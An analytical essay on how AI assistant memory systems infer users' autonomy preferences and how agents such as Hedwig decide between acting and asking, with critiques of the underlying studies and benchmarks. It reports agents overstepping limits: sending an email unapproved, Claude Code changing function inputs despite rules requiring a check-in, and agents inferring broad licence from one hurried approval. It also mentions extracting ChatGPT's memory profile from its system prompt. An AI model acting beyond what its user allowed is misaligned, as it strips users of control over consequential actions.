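The directional default matters because the assistant's own replies can influence what it believes about the user. Nous Research says the preset enables answers about the user "based on what the user said and the AI replied". Plastic Labs says, more narrowly, that one peer's view of another depends only on what the other peer said in sessions they shared. The two accounts are consistent if Honcho derives its stored conclusions from the developer's messages alone but lets the Dialectic agent consult the assistant's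 replies when answering a question. This seems the most likely reading, though neither company states it.

Honcho needs to use some of the assistant's replies, because "Yes, go ahead" means nothing without the proposal it answers. But it may then treat something the assistant assumed as something the user confirmed. Suppose the assistant writes, "Since you like me to handle things myself, I've updated the tests," and the developer replies only about the tests. If Honcho later uses that sentence as evidence of what she likes, it is using the assistant's guess to support the same guess. The experts in the Lumière study made a similar mistake.

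Nous Research offers a setting for people who do not want the assistant to "re-model the user from its own replies". The setting turns off the assistant's observation of others, which Nous Research defines as whether the assistant's peer observes the user's messages. It is hard to see how turning that off would exclude the assistant's replies.

The companies' accounts leave unclear whether separate assistants share what they learn about a user. A Hermes user can run one profile for coding and another for personal tasks. In Nous Research's main description, each profile sees only its own observations and conclusions, but in the *Honcho* instructions, all profiles share the same view of the user. With a shared view, a preference for terse answers that the developer showed at work could also affect the answers she gets on personal tasks.

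### Where a hasty generalisation can enter

In the first session, the developer immediately approved the edits to her test files. Suppose she typed "yes, go ahead" because she was late for a meeting. An accurate explicit conclusion would be "The user approved edits to two test files." If the Deriver writes "The user approves test edits without review", it infers a habit from one event.

Honcho's definition of an explicit conclusion rules this out, but the mistake is easy to make. In 2025, Plastic Labs illustrated its categories with an invented conversation in which Alice says that on Sunday she got up early for her usual run before church. The company's list of explicit conclusions includes "Alice goes to church on Sundays". That is probably true, but she mentioned one Sunday, and she called only the run usual.

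The Dreamer can generalise even if the Deriver does not. It needs two source conclusions to identify a pattern, but Plastic Labs does not require them to come from different sessions. If the Deriver writes one conclusion for each test file, a single hurried approval could produce enough conclusions to meet the requirement, and further files would raise the confidence level. This is the same error as treating five approvals in two minutes as five independent pieces of evidence.

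After three short sessions, Honcho may not have the 50 new conclusions that the Dreamer needs. The generalisation can then happen when Hermes asks its question. The Dialectic agent finds that the user approved test edits and objected to an email. It could answer that she has accepted edits to tests but wants to approve emails. It could also answer that she likes the assistant to work independently. That answer is shorter and sounds more useful, but it would allow the assistant to send the next email without her approval.

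The Hermes agent can also add conclusions itself. The *Honcho* instructions encourage it to save specific facts, such as "Prefers terse answers". If the developer pastes her two-sentence version of the build explanation into the chat, the agent might save that conclusion about her, even though she shortened the text for someone else.

A self-audit could catch some of these errors. If the first pass concludes that the developer likes independent work, the audit can find her objection to the email in a recent session, find that her only approval concerned test files, and narrow the claim. It cannot detect the meeting, because she never mentioned it. If the first pass and the self-audit misinterpret the approval in the same way, the reconciliation will find no contradiction between them.

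When a fact changes, such as the user's employer, the Dreamer deletes the old conclusion and writes a new one. But if it mistakes the email objection for a change of mind about independent work in general, it may delete an accurate conclusion about test edits.

According to the *Honcho* instructions, Honcho "self-heals" incorrect conclusions over time, so the agent needs to delete conclusions only to remove personal information. This is too optimistic for autonomy preferences, because the Dreamer can correct a conclusion only when it receives contrary evidence, and it will receive little about test edits once the assistant stops asking about them.

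### The experiment behind the design

Plastic Labs' early research used a different method of catching mistakes, called violation of expectation. The term comes from developmental psychology and means learning from the gap between a prediction and what happened. Leer, Trost and Voruganti (2023) applied the idea to Bloom, the company's AI tutor, in *Violation of Expectation via Metacognitive Prompting Reduces Theory of Mind Prediction Error*. They measured theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, intentions and other mental states to someone else, by how well the language model GPT-4 predicted a student's next message.

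Before each student message, GPT-4 wrote down what the student might be thinking, what the student was likely to say next, and what further information would improve the prediction. The system searched for that information among facts from earlier conversations, and GPT-4 used the results to revise its prediction. When the student's message arrived, GPT-4 described how the message differed from the prediction and derived facts about the student from the difference. The system checked these facts for duplicates before storing them.

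The comparison used real conversations with Bloom. The full method was active in 59 of them, and in the other 55 GPT-4 predicted the student's message from the current conversation alone. GPT-4 then rated every prediction against what the student actually wrote.

| GPT-4's rating of the prediction | With the method (329 messages) | Without it (637 messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Very accurate | 10.6% | 15.1% |
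| Somewhat accurate | 23.7% | 12.1% |
| Neutral | 5.2% | 3.5% |
| Poor | 27.4% | 26.7% |
| Wrong | 33.1% | 42.7% |

The share of "wrong" predictions was 22.4 per cent lower with the method. Leer and colleagues also compared good predictions (the top two ratings) with bad ones (the bottom two), leaving out neutral ratings. Of these, 36 per cent were good with the method and 28 per cent without it, a statistically significant difference (chi-square 5.97, p < 0.05). But the share of very accurate predictions fell by almost a third with the method, and most predictions were poor or wrong in both groups.

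The result is weak evidence that the method works. GPT-4 rated its own predictions, and no human checked the ratings. The statistical test treats every message as independent, although messages from the same conversation share a student and a topic. The method also made Bloom slower, which the researchers think is why conversations averaged about six messages with it and twelve without. The two groups of predictions therefore came from different points in a conversation. Because the method combined stored facts with an extra round of revision, the experiment cannot show how much of the benefit came from learning from violated expectations and how much from a second attempt.

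*Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of research on how language models monitor their own reasoning, cites the experiment as showing that this kind of prompting reduces prediction error. It doesn't mention these problems, though it describes the wider findings on theory of mind in language models as mixed. Predicting a student's next message is also different from knowing how the student wants to be taught. A tutor could correctly predict "I don't get it" after every explanation without learning whether the student wants a hint or the full answer.

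### From prediction to logic

By August 2025, Plastic Labs had organised its approach around formal logic. It added two less certain kinds of conclusion to the explicit and deductive ones. Inductive conclusions generalise from several others, as in "the developer approved three sets of test edits, so she usually approves them". Abductive conclusions offer the simplest explanation for behaviour, as in "she approves them because she trusts the assistant with tests". A conclusion may use only more certain conclusions as premises, and it must list them. An explanation of the developer's behaviour therefore cannot be a premise for a deduction.

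Honcho lists the premises for its conclusions, which are something like the justifications that let Grundy find its mistakes. But a premise shows only where a conclusion came from, so an inference can be bad even when its premise is accurate. For example, "she approved the edits at once" is true, but it does not imply that "she does not need to see test edits."

The company trained Neuromancer XR, a version of the open model Qwen3-8B, to write explicit and deductive conclusions, using about 10,000 examples that people had selected and edited. The untrained model often speculated. For instance, it wrote that Alice was likely seeking reassurance about owning a pet, and labelled this a deduction. The training examples avoided words that suggest speculation, which probably reduced the problem. But when the trained model does speculate, it may omit the "likely" that would have warned a reader.

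Plastic Labs also announced a second model, Neuromancer MR, for inductive and abductive conclusions. These matter most for working style, since users seldom say how they like to delegate. The company's current documentation assigns pattern-finding to the Dreamer and lists better inductive and abductive reasoning as still under development.

Plastic Labs does not now document a stage that predicts the user's next message and compares it with the real one, although it says that the Dreamer forms hypotheses to test against new data. Explicit prediction had an advantage for inferring autonomy preferences. If the system had predicted that the developer would welcome the email, her objection in the next message would have exposed the error. With logic alone, the system adds the objection as another conclusion and keeps the mistaken belief until a later stage detects the conflict.

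### What the benchmarks test

In December 2025, Plastic Labs published its main evidence for Honcho, which comes from three benchmarks of long-term memory. LongMem S has 500 questions, each with a history of about 115,000 tokens (words or parts of words) spread over about 50 sessions. LoCoMo uses much shorter conversations of about 16,000 tokens. BEAM goes up to ten million tokens and grades answers from 0 to 1. The company compared Claude Haiku 4.5 on its own with the same model inside Honcho.

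| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5 alone | Honcho with Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| LongMem S | 62.6% | 90.4% |
| LoCoMo | 83.9% | 89.9% |
| BEAM, 100,000 tokens | 0.53 | 0.63 |

Plastic Labs ran these tests itself, and language models judged the answers. For LoCoMo, the company replaced the original scoring rule with a language-model judge. In its August 2025 tests, the judge's instructions also allowed it to accept answers that differed from the official one if it judged the official one unfair. The company made these changes because the original rule penalises correct answers for being long and some official answers are doubtful, but they make the results difficult to compare with those of other systems.

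Plastic Labs acknowledges that Honcho's gain with the stronger model Gemini 3 Pro is unimpressive. The model scored 92.0 per cent on LongMem S on its own and 92.6 per cent with Honcho. The company's case for Honcho is stronger on scale and cost. On the ten-million-token version of BEAM, which is more text than the models could read at once, Honcho scored 0.406, compared with 0.266 for the best system in the paper that introduced the benchmark.

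All three benchmarks mainly test whether a system can find and combine things that someone said. Honcho answered 27 of 30 questions correctly in LongMem's preference category and scored 0.95 in BEAM's preference-following category at 500,000 tokens, but Plastic Labs treats these as easy questions that require little more than recall. None of the reported categories tests whether a system that sees a user approve test edits and object to an email can work out which actions need a check-in. The company lists "What does this person want?" among the questions it cares about and says that benchmarks do not test for them.

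The benchmark configurations also differ from what a Hermes user gets. The Dreamer was off for LongMem S and for three of the four sizes of BEAM, so those scores don't measure the patterns it finds. Each benchmark question specified the information needed, whereas Hermes's automatic question asks for whatever is relevant. Plastic Labs sees an advantage in answers with 500 to 1,000 tokens of extra context, but Hermes by default cuts the answer to 600 characters, which leaves little room for the exceptions that an autonomy preference usually needs.

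## Other ways assistants store a picture of the user

Hermes can remember a user without Honcho, using its own notes files and a searchable archive of past sessions. Other assistants store extracted facts, or statements about the user with a confidence rating. These formats differ in how much of the original evidence they keep and how much of the stored information the language model receives when it makes a decision.

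### Notes files

Nous Research's *Persistent Memory* describes two text files that the Hermes agent keeps. MEMORY.md holds the agent's notes on projects and tools, and USER.md holds the user's preferences, communication style and workflow habits. Hermes writes to both files during a conversation, and a background review can add more after a turn. At the start of each session, Hermes copies both files in full into the system prompt.

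The developer's objection to the email could become the line "Wants to approve emails before they go out." Hermes saves the line to disk at once but doesn't add it to the prompt until a new session begins. The current session still has her objection in the conversation. A second session that was already running has neither the objection nor the line, so it could send another email.

USER.md is limited to 1,375 characters, which typically holds five to ten entries. That is about 49 characters for each of the 28 settings that MemPABench tracks per user. When the file is full, Hermes must shorten or remove old entries before adding a new one. Nous Research recommends dense entries, and its example of a bad one opens with the date and the user's request, details that would help the agent judge later whether a preference still applies.

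Merging entries risks losing facts. Hermes used to have a command that replaced a whole entry. Models used it to change a few words and deleted the other facts in the entry, so Nous Research removed the command.

Claude Code has a similar system called auto memory. Claude writes the notes itself and labels each one as being about the user, feedback, the project or an outside reference. "Feedback" includes both corrections and approaches the user confirmed, so either the developer's objection or her hurried approval could become a note. Each note has its own file, and an index lists them all. Claude Code loads up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index at the start of a conversation, but Claude opens the notes themselves only when it needs them. Claude may not read a note about emails unless its line in the index makes its relevance clear.

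Claude Code records when Claude last wrote each note, which USER.md does not, but rewording an old note makes it look recent. By default, notes apply to one code repository, so the developer might have to object to emails again in her next project. Claude Code deletes session transcripts after a set period but keeps the notes, so a note can outlast the only record of why Claude wrote it.

### Past messages

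Hermes stores the full message history of every session, including tool calls, according to Nous Research's *Sessions*. The agent can search this archive by keyword. The search returns the original messages unsummarised, and the agent can scroll through the messages around them.

The archive contains no conclusions, so it doesn't need revising when the user changes her mind. It keeps the developer's exact words, "Check with me before you email anyone", next to the email that prompted them. But the agent has to decide to search the archive, and then interpret her words afresh each time. A keyword search for "contacting the client" would probably miss her objection, though a search for "email" would find it.

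### Extracted facts

Mem0 uses a language model to extract important information from a conversation and stores it as short pieces of text. It measures similarity by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Li and colleagues class Mem0 as retrieval-based memory, along with the memory system MemOS and a simple search-and-insert baseline.

Similarity to a request is a poor guide to which interaction preferences matter. If the developer asks the assistant to fix a failed build, the search may miss a stored fact about emails because it has little in common with her request. The assistant may still email a colleague to finish the job. Li and colleagues found that retrieval-based systems rarely supplied an applicable interaction preference when the agent had to choose. File memory avoids this problem because the model reads every entry.

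Extraction can also lose information. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) tested Mem0 on LongMemEval, whose conversations are short enough for current models to read in full. GPT-5.5 answered 94.4 per cent of questions correctly when it read the conversations directly and 72.2 per cent when it relied on Mem0. But on the million-token version of BEAM, Mem0 raised the score from 51.2 to 62.6 per cent. Both tests used a small model, Qwen-3.5-9B, for extraction, and a stronger one might have lost less. Like Honcho's benchmark results, these scores mainly measure recall.

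### Propositions with confidence values

General User Models, a method published by Omar Shaikh and colleagues in 2025, infers statements about a person from observations of their computer use. Shao and colleagues adapted it for Coco, a desktop assistant. In Coco's version, a language model writes each statement, or proposition, with its reasoning and the identifiers of the supporting observations. The model also rates its confidence from 1 to 10 and assigns a decay value from 1 (short-lived information) to 10 (durable information).

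The model compares each new proposition with the most similar existing ones. If they overlap, the model can merge, split or rewrite them and update the links to the evidence. After an objection to one email, for example, it could narrow an earlier proposition that the developer likes independent work.

Like Grundy's entries and Honcho's conclusions, these propositions refer to the evidence they are based on. But the language model outputs the confidence value directly, whereas Grundy calculated its ratings.

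The table shows how each format might store the developer's objection if she made it on 12 May. The wording and ratings are invented.

| Format | Stored entry | Context | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USER.md | "Wants to approve emails before they go out." | only what the sentence includes | none, unless Hermes writes one | none |
| Claude Code auto memory | "Ask before emailing anyone." Type: feedback. Modified: 12 May. | the project, plus anything Claude adds | when Claude last wrote the note | only what Claude writes down |
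| Session archive | "Check with me before you email anyone." | the whole session | 12 May | her own message |
| Extracted fact | "User wants to be asked before emails are sent." | only what the sentence includes | depends on the system | depends on the system |
| Proposition | "Prefers to approve emails to colleagues." Confidence 4, decay 8, observation 212. | the sentence and the linked observation | from the observation | the linked observation |

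The proposition has the best record of its origins, but it is wrong. The developer said "anyone", and the model narrowed this to colleagues. The link to observation 212 helps only if a model or a person follows it. An agent that sees only the proposition might email a client without asking.

### Inferring when to help from the screen

Coco takes screenshots and matches them with mouse and keyboard actions, which gives it a much larger record to learn from than a chat log. It drops frames that are almost identical. A model that Shao and colleagues call the Observer Agent processes several seconds of activity at a time. It writes a short observation, the user's likely goal, a reason, and a yes-or-no decision on whether to offer help.

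After a "yes", a second agent prepares a suggestion and can search Coco's memory to tailor it. The user then sees a small pop-up she can click to open the suggestion. A click counts as evidence that she wanted the offer, and dismissing or ignoring the pop-up counts as evidence that she did not.

A system that learned only from these reactions could gradually stop offering help, and would then receive no feedback. Coco therefore searches past activity for signs that the user needed help while it stayed silent, such as repeating an operation or opening another AI tool, and treats its silence in those cases as a mistake. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that this search finds possible opportunities to help, not confirmed preferences. Their search prompt also tells the model not to infer a preference from the user's silence, yet Coco does so whenever it counts an ignored pop-up as a rejection.

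When the feedback contradicts a decision, a model rewrites the observation and the likely goal to fit the corrected answer. The rewrite must stay within the original record and must not mention the correction, and it may go into long-term memory. Since propositions cite observations as evidence, some of that evidence may be an unmarked later revision.

Coco uses the corrected examples to adapt the Observer Agent. It either trains a small set of additional weights or edits a list of up to 50 rules in the agent's prompt. The rules fall under four headings: when to support, when to stay silent, how to support, and general. One of the researchers used Coco for a week and examined the rules it wrote.

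- By the second day, a visible "TODO" was a cue to offer help, and technical output was a cue to stay silent.
- On the fifth day, Coco distinguished filling in a TODO, when help was welcome, from reading through the whole document, when it was not.
- By the seventh day, it had learned to help with gaps that needed new text, but to leave the user alone when she was adding content she had already verified.

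Coco's rules are more specific than a setting such as "contacts the user when a relevant event occurs", but they are about when to offer help. Because Coco waits for a click before showing its suggestion, it gathers little evidence about what a user would let it do alone.

#### How well it works

Shao and colleagues first tested Coco on OSWorld-Persona, a benchmark they built from recordings of 108 computer tasks. They gave a language model, Kimi-K2.6, descriptions of four invented users and had it label whether each user would want help at each moment. People then checked the moments marked "yes" and removed those where they found no basis for help.

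The next table gives F1 scores for Qwen-3.5-9B before and after Coco adapted its rules. The last column shows what an agent would score if it offered help at every moment, calculated from the benchmark's published label counts.

| Simulated user | Moments when help is wanted | Before | After | Always offering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation first | 42% | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Eager hands-on | 81% | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
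| Learning-oriented | 4% | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| Reserved drafts | 13% | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Average | 35% | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

Most of the improvement comes from the two users who want help most often, and always offering help would score higher for both. Always offering help averages 0.44, which is also higher than the scores of the best adapted versions of the other two models Shao and colleagues tested (0.43 and 0.35).

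Coco seems to have learned mainly which users want a lot of help, and something about when they want it. Shao and colleagues argue that it did more than learn to interrupt often, because its accuracy also rose, from 65 to 78 per cent. Constant offers would be right only 35 per cent of the time, but always helping the first two users and never helping the others would be right 77 per cent of the time, with an average F1 of 0.37. Coco's false alarm rate rose from 5 to 25 per cent, which Shao and colleagues describe as slightly higher.

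The written description of each user was less useful than the examples. The unadapted model averaged 0.39 when given the description that Kimi-K2.6 had used. Coco may have learned from the examples where the boundaries of a preference lie, or it may have learned how Kimi tends to judge.

Ten people then used Coco on their own computers for a week. Coco's average F1 score across them rose from 0.199 to 0.515, with six starting at zero because Coco made no helpful suggestions on the first day. This is better evidence than the benchmark because the reactions came from real users. There was no comparison group, though, and users were also adapting to Coco, which may explain part of the gain. One participant, for example, liked Coco's suggestion of quiz questions and kept using it. The score also counts a missed opportunity only when someone asked Coco for help, so it excludes times when people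 wanted help but did not ask.

### What ChatGPT and Claude infer from past chats

OpenAI does not consistently separate what users tell ChatGPT to remember from what it infers. *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* defines saved memories as details that a user explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember, as distinct from information it takes from past chats. *Memory in ChatGPT* says they can also include details that ChatGPT saves because they seem useful.

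The newer system relies less on requests. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that combines information from many conversations and keeps revising the result. OpenAI introduced the first version in April 2025 alongside saved memories, and the 2026 version can work without them. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the system's output as a prose profile with categories such as work, hobbies and travel, rather than a list of facts.

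OpenAI's example of revision is a planned trip to Singapore in July, which becomes a past trip once July is over. Preferences about help seldom have an end date, so the system can't tell from the date alone whether the developer still wants to approve emails. It has to detect a change in her behaviour.

OpenAI says that ChatGPT uses implicit preferences, but its example, showing local options to someone who lives near San Francisco, is a preference about content. The clearest evidence that ChatGPT has inferred how people want it to respond is older and unofficial. In early May 2025, security researcher Johann Rehberger prompted ChatGPT to reveal the profile in its system prompt and published the results in Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You*. One section, "Assistant Response Preferences", consisted of "assumed user preferences based on past conversations" and had 15 entries for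 his main account.

One entry described him as preferring structured formats such as XML and JSON, and summarised the requests behind that conclusion. Another described him as running complex tests of AI manipulation, which concerns his work rather than how he wants replies. Every entry he saw had the tag "Confidence=high", so for those entries the rating could not help a model tell a well-supported preference from a guess.

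The profile also contained the messages he had typed in about 40 recent chats, without ChatGPT's replies. In that format, the developer's "yes, go ahead" would appear without the proposal she was approving.

Rehberger checked his findings on two accounts but warned that ChatGPT might have invented some details. Later that month, the programmer Simon Willison published a prompt for displaying the same sections. The prompt names the sections it asks for, so a model could make up text to fill them, and its output is only weak confirmation of Rehberger's findings. OpenAI has rebuilt the system since then, and the 2025 sections may no longer exist.

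Willison reported that, in 2025, Claude's chat assistant consulted past chats through tool calls that the user could see, with filters for date and project. This resembles Hermes's session archive more than ChatGPT's profile, because Claude had to work out afresh what an old conversation implied about the user. In Claude Code, Claude now saves such inferences as auto memory and can reuse them without rereading the conversation.

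## How an inferred preference decides whether the agent acts or asks

Even if the user model correctly records that the developer lets test edits through without review, the agent has to decide whether to make the next edit without asking. That depends partly on how much a question would annoy her and how much trouble an unwanted edit would cause. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) showed how software can weigh these factors. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the user or the software can take the next step.

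His example was LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft Outlook. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something, using a classifier trained on about 1,000 messages. It could then fill in a draft appointment, ask whether she wanted one, or do nothing.

Horvitz gives each outcome a utility, a number from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). If p is the probability that the user wants the help, the expected utility of acting is:

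p × (utility of acting when she wants it) + (1 − p) × (utility of acting when she doesn't)

The expected utilities of asking and of doing nothing have the same form, and the software chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Asking usually does less harm than acting if the user doesn't want help, but is usually less useful if they do. LookOut therefore did nothing when p was low, asked when it was in the middle, and acted when it was high.

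The thresholds between these responses depend on the situation. The threshold for acting rises when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted action is worse then, and falls when she is in a hurry, because failing to help is worse. LookOut's users could also state an autonomy preference directly by entering their own utilities or thresholds.

### A simple rule

An agent that already has a task can seldom just do nothing, so its choice is mostly between acting and asking. Let I be the cost of asking, L the cost of an unwanted action, and p the probability that the user would approve. Asking costs I whatever she answers. Acting without asking costs nothing if she would have approved and L if she would not, so its expected cost is (1 − p)L. Acting is cheaper when:

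(1 − p)L < I, which is the same as p > 1 − I/L

If an unwanted action costs ten times as much as a question, the agent should act without asking only when p is above 0.90.

Suppose there is a 95 per cent chance that the developer would approve a test edit, and the same chance that she would approve an email. If an unwanted edit is twice as bad for her as being asked a question, the agent should act when the chance of approval is above 50 per cent, so it should make the edit. If an unwanted email is 50 times as bad as a question, the chance must be above 98 per cent, so the agent should ask. She can therefore accept unreviewed edits and object to an unreviewed email without being inconsistent.

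Approvals are mainly evidence about p, but an autonomy preference also concerns I and L. For the manager who still wants to see every expense claim he signs, p is close to 1 but I is zero, so the threshold is 1 and the agent should always ask.

The rule also assumes that a question always prevents an unwanted action. If the user reads carelessly and stops only half of the unwanted actions, a question is worth half as much, and the threshold in the ten-to-one case falls from 0.90 to 0.80. The agent would then ask inattentive users less often, even though clearer questions might serve them better.

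### How Hedwig learns when to check in

Hedwig, a coding agent that runs in the terminal, decides whether to act or ask based on the developer's past behaviour. Before building it, Shukla, Feng and Wang (*Hedwig*, 2026) surveyed 21 people who use coding agents, all but one with at least eight years of programming experience. Eleven wanted check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. Their most common worries were subtle bugs that pass review (13 people) and losing their understanding of the code (12), and fewer check-ins could make both worse.

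Some of Hedwig's limits are hard constraints. If the developer writes "never write to files under config/prod/", Hedwig shows her its interpretation of the rule and asks her to confirm it. The program that runs the language model then blocks such writes, whatever the model outputs.

Hedwig uses softer preferences as guidance. It stores corrections and instructions as short pieces of text and adds the ones relevant to the current task to the model's prompt. In a two-session demonstration, the agent asked in the first session how a new function should receive its inputs. The developer's answer was in the prompt for the second session, and the agent did not ask again. Hedwig's own rules triggered three check-ins in each session, so in this case the agent asked less because it had the stored answer.

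For actions that no hard constraint covers, Hedwig uses logistic regression, which multiplies each feature of a proposed action by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The 13 features include the size of the change, how much other code it could affect, whether it involves security, and how often the developer has approved or denied similar actions. The weights start at values based on the designers' assumptions, and Hedwig adjusts them after each decision. It keeps separate weights for each code repository, so approvals in a hobby project don't loosen control over a work project.

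The language model has no access to the scores or weights, but its stated confidence is one of the features. An overconfident model can therefore end up acting without asking more often.

#### The three score bands

In the demonstration, Hedwig used two cut-offs.

| Score | What Hedwig does |
|---|---|
| Above 0.90 | acts and lists the action only in the session summary |
| 0.20 to 0.90 | acts and flags the action for inspection after the run |
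| Below 0.20 | asks first |

If the score is the probability that the developer would approve, then at 0.20 Hedwig acts despite an 80 per cent chance that she would refuse. Under the simple rule, that makes sense only if an unwanted action is at most 1.25 times as bad as a question, because 1 − 1/1.25 is 0.20. Shukla and colleagues estimate that an unnecessary check-in takes two seconds of the developer's time. If an unwanted change takes a minute to put right, it takes 30 times as long, and the threshold should be about 0.97.

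Flagging makes the low cut-off more reasonable, because an unwanted action does less harm if the developer soon finds and reverses it. Suppose, for illustration, that inspecting a flagged action is a tenth as much trouble for her as a check-in, reversing it is half as much, and an unwanted action that she misses is ten times as much. If she catches every unwanted action, acting and flagging is less trouble than asking at any score. If she catches nine in ten, this holds only at scores above about 0.38, and if she catches half, only above about 0.83. A cut-off of 0.20 therefore relies on developers reading the flags very carefully.

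Carefully reviewing the agent's work does little to help after it has sent an email or permanently deleted a file. Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that Hedwig does not yet account for whether a change is reversible. In addition to the score, its safeguards include asking for approval of plans that involve several files and running the project's tests before it finishes.

#### The test

Shukla and colleagues compared Hedwig with Claude Code on two small programming tasks with 11 write operations in total. They invented a cautious developer, who denies changes to APIs, data models and configuration, and a permissive one, who approves almost everything. Hedwig learned each developer's preferences from 20 synthetic decisions, replayed three times. Claude Code received the same preferences as written rules, except in one further run, when it received none. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged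 which operations needed a check-in.

| System | Developer | Check-ins | Needed check-ins made | Unnecessary check-ins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedwig | cautious | 6 | 4 of 4 | 2 |
| Claude Code with rules | cautious | 2 | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| Claude Code without rules | cautious | 0 | 0 of 4 | 0 |
| Hedwig | permissive | 4 | none needed | 4 |
| Claude Code with rules | permissive | 0 | none needed | 0 |

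For the cautious developer, Hedwig made all of the needed check-ins (recall of 1.00), while Claude Code with written rules made half of them (0.50). Claude Code changed the inputs of two functions without asking, although its rules explicitly required it to.

This is a good result for Hedwig's safeguards but weak evidence that it learned from the developers' histories. Although the two histories were very different, they changed the number of check-ins only from six to four. All four needed check-ins concerned new or changed public functions, which Hedwig is designed to keep asking about even when it trusts the developer, so a fixed rule might have caught them all. The test, which Shukla and colleagues call illustrative, also had no real developers and only one run per condition, and Hedwig started with a history while Claude Code did not.

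#### What the weights suggest

The paper's appendix gives another reason for doubt. One of Hedwig's features measures how risky a type of change is, with high values for API changes and low values for documentation and tests. Shukla and colleagues report how far training shifted the weight on this feature, treating a positive shift as favouring automatic approval and a negative one as favouring a check-in.

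Training moved the weight on risk in the wrong direction for both developers, by +0.24 for the cautious one and −0.33 for the permissive one. It made Hedwig more likely to approve risky changes for the developer who denies them, and less likely for the one who approves them. For each standard deviation of extra risk, training multiplied the odds of approval by about 1.27 for the cautious developer and 0.72 for the permissive one.

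Elsewhere in the paper, Shukla and colleagues read a shift of +0.13 in the same weight as penalising API changes, which contradicts their convention. Reversing the convention would not fix this, because earlier denials would then make approval more likely.

The published figures do not show that Hedwig learned which changes each developer worries about. They may have an innocent explanation, such as a labelling error. They are also changes from the starting weights, so the cautious developer's final weight could still favour check-ins, and other features could compensate.

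### When to ask during a long task

Hedwig scores one action at a time, but in a long task a small early mistake can take a lot of work to fix because later steps build on it. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks each. Participants usually compared the final result with what they wanted. If it was wrong, they searched from the beginning for the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the later steps. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end.

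The researchers turned this pattern into a model that schedules check-ins. For each point where the user could next check, the model adds the time the check takes to the expected time for finding an error and redoing the work. It works backwards from the last step to find the schedule with the lowest expected total time. In one example, five steps have success rates of 70, 70, 90, 85 and 85 per cent, and every action takes the same amount of time. Once the user has verified the first step, the best schedule is to check after steps two, three and five.

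Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. The scheduled checks cut the average time per task by 13.54 per cent, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds. They reduced the time by about 29 per cent when the error came early and about 2 per cent when it came in the middle, but added 4.5 per cent when it came late. Thirty-nine participants (81 per cent) preferred the scheduled checks, and seven preferred checking only at the end.

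The estimate of time saved is probably too high for an agent with the accuracy the researchers assumed, because all the paired trials they compared contained an error. At their assumed success rates, the agent would complete about a third of tasks without an error, and extra checks would only add time to those tasks. A more accurate agent would need even fewer checks.

The probabilities in this model describe whether the agent did a step correctly, so a perfect schedule could still fail to match what the user wants to approve. The model also counts only time, so a wrong email counts the same as a wrong item in a shopping basket if each takes a minute to correct. Participants wanted more checks on important tasks, such as planning a trip, and fewer on tasks that seemed trivial, such as shopping, even though agents often failed at those. Shukla and colleagues suggest adding this kind of scheduling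 to Hedwig. That would combine estimates of the agent's reliability with evidence about the developer.

### Asking first and learning afterwards

Hedwig asks mainly for permission, but an agent may also need to ask for information. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) tested a system that asks the user when an instruction is ambiguous and its memory contains no relevant preference. The system stores the answer, acts, and updates its memory if the user corrects it. In their example, an agent learns that Kate's favourite drink is Coke and brings her one when she is sleepy. She corrects it, and it learns that she prefers tea when she is sleepy.

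Language models simulated 40 users instructing a household robot and 20 users instructing an online shopping agent. Each agent learned the users' preferences and then took a test without feedback. After the preferences were changed, each agent learned again and took a second test. The table shows the percentage of tasks each version completed correctly.

| Version | Robot, first test | Robot, after the change | Shopping, first test | Shopping, after the change |
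|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Asks before acting | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Learns from corrections | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Does both | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

After the change, the robot that only asked before acting did worse than the robot with no memory. Its outdated notes made each instruction seem clear, so it rarely asked. This did not happen in the shopping test. There, the version that only asked before acting improved after the change, but it remained well behind the versions that learned from corrections.

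Adding questions to corrections raised the final scores by only 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points. Asking helped mainly earlier, when it prevented mistakes that the agent would otherwise have had to make to learn.

Liang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for learning from corrections. If preferences change and the agent never uses feedback after acting, its expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to the number of tasks. If it learns from the first mistake after each change, it makes at most about one mistake per change. This assumes that the user corrects the mistake and that the correction reveals the right action. But users often let mistakes pass or fix them without telling the agent.

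Making one mistake each time a preference changes does little harm when the result is a wrong drink, but it can do serious harm when the preference concerns autonomy. If the developer used to let the agent email clients and no longer does, the agent would discover the change by sending an email she did not want. Learning from corrections therefore suits actions that are easy to undo.

### Limits that a learned preference should not override

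The simple rule helps explain why some actions should always need approval. As L rises, the threshold approaches 1, and the agent needs far more evidence that the user's approval rate exceeds it. The last column below shows how many approvals in a row would give 95 per cent confidence that the rate is above the threshold.

| Cost of an unwanted action | Threshold for acting | Approvals needed |
|---|---|---|
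| 2 times the cost of asking | 0.50 | 5 |
| 10 times | 0.90 | 29 |
| 100 times | 0.99 | 299 |
| 1,000 times | 0.999 | 2,995 |

These figures assume that the user considers each request separately, so in practice the agent would need more approvals. Few people will ever approve 3,000 bank transfers or database deletions, so a system could reach such a threshold only by relying on evidence from other kinds of action, such as edits to test files.

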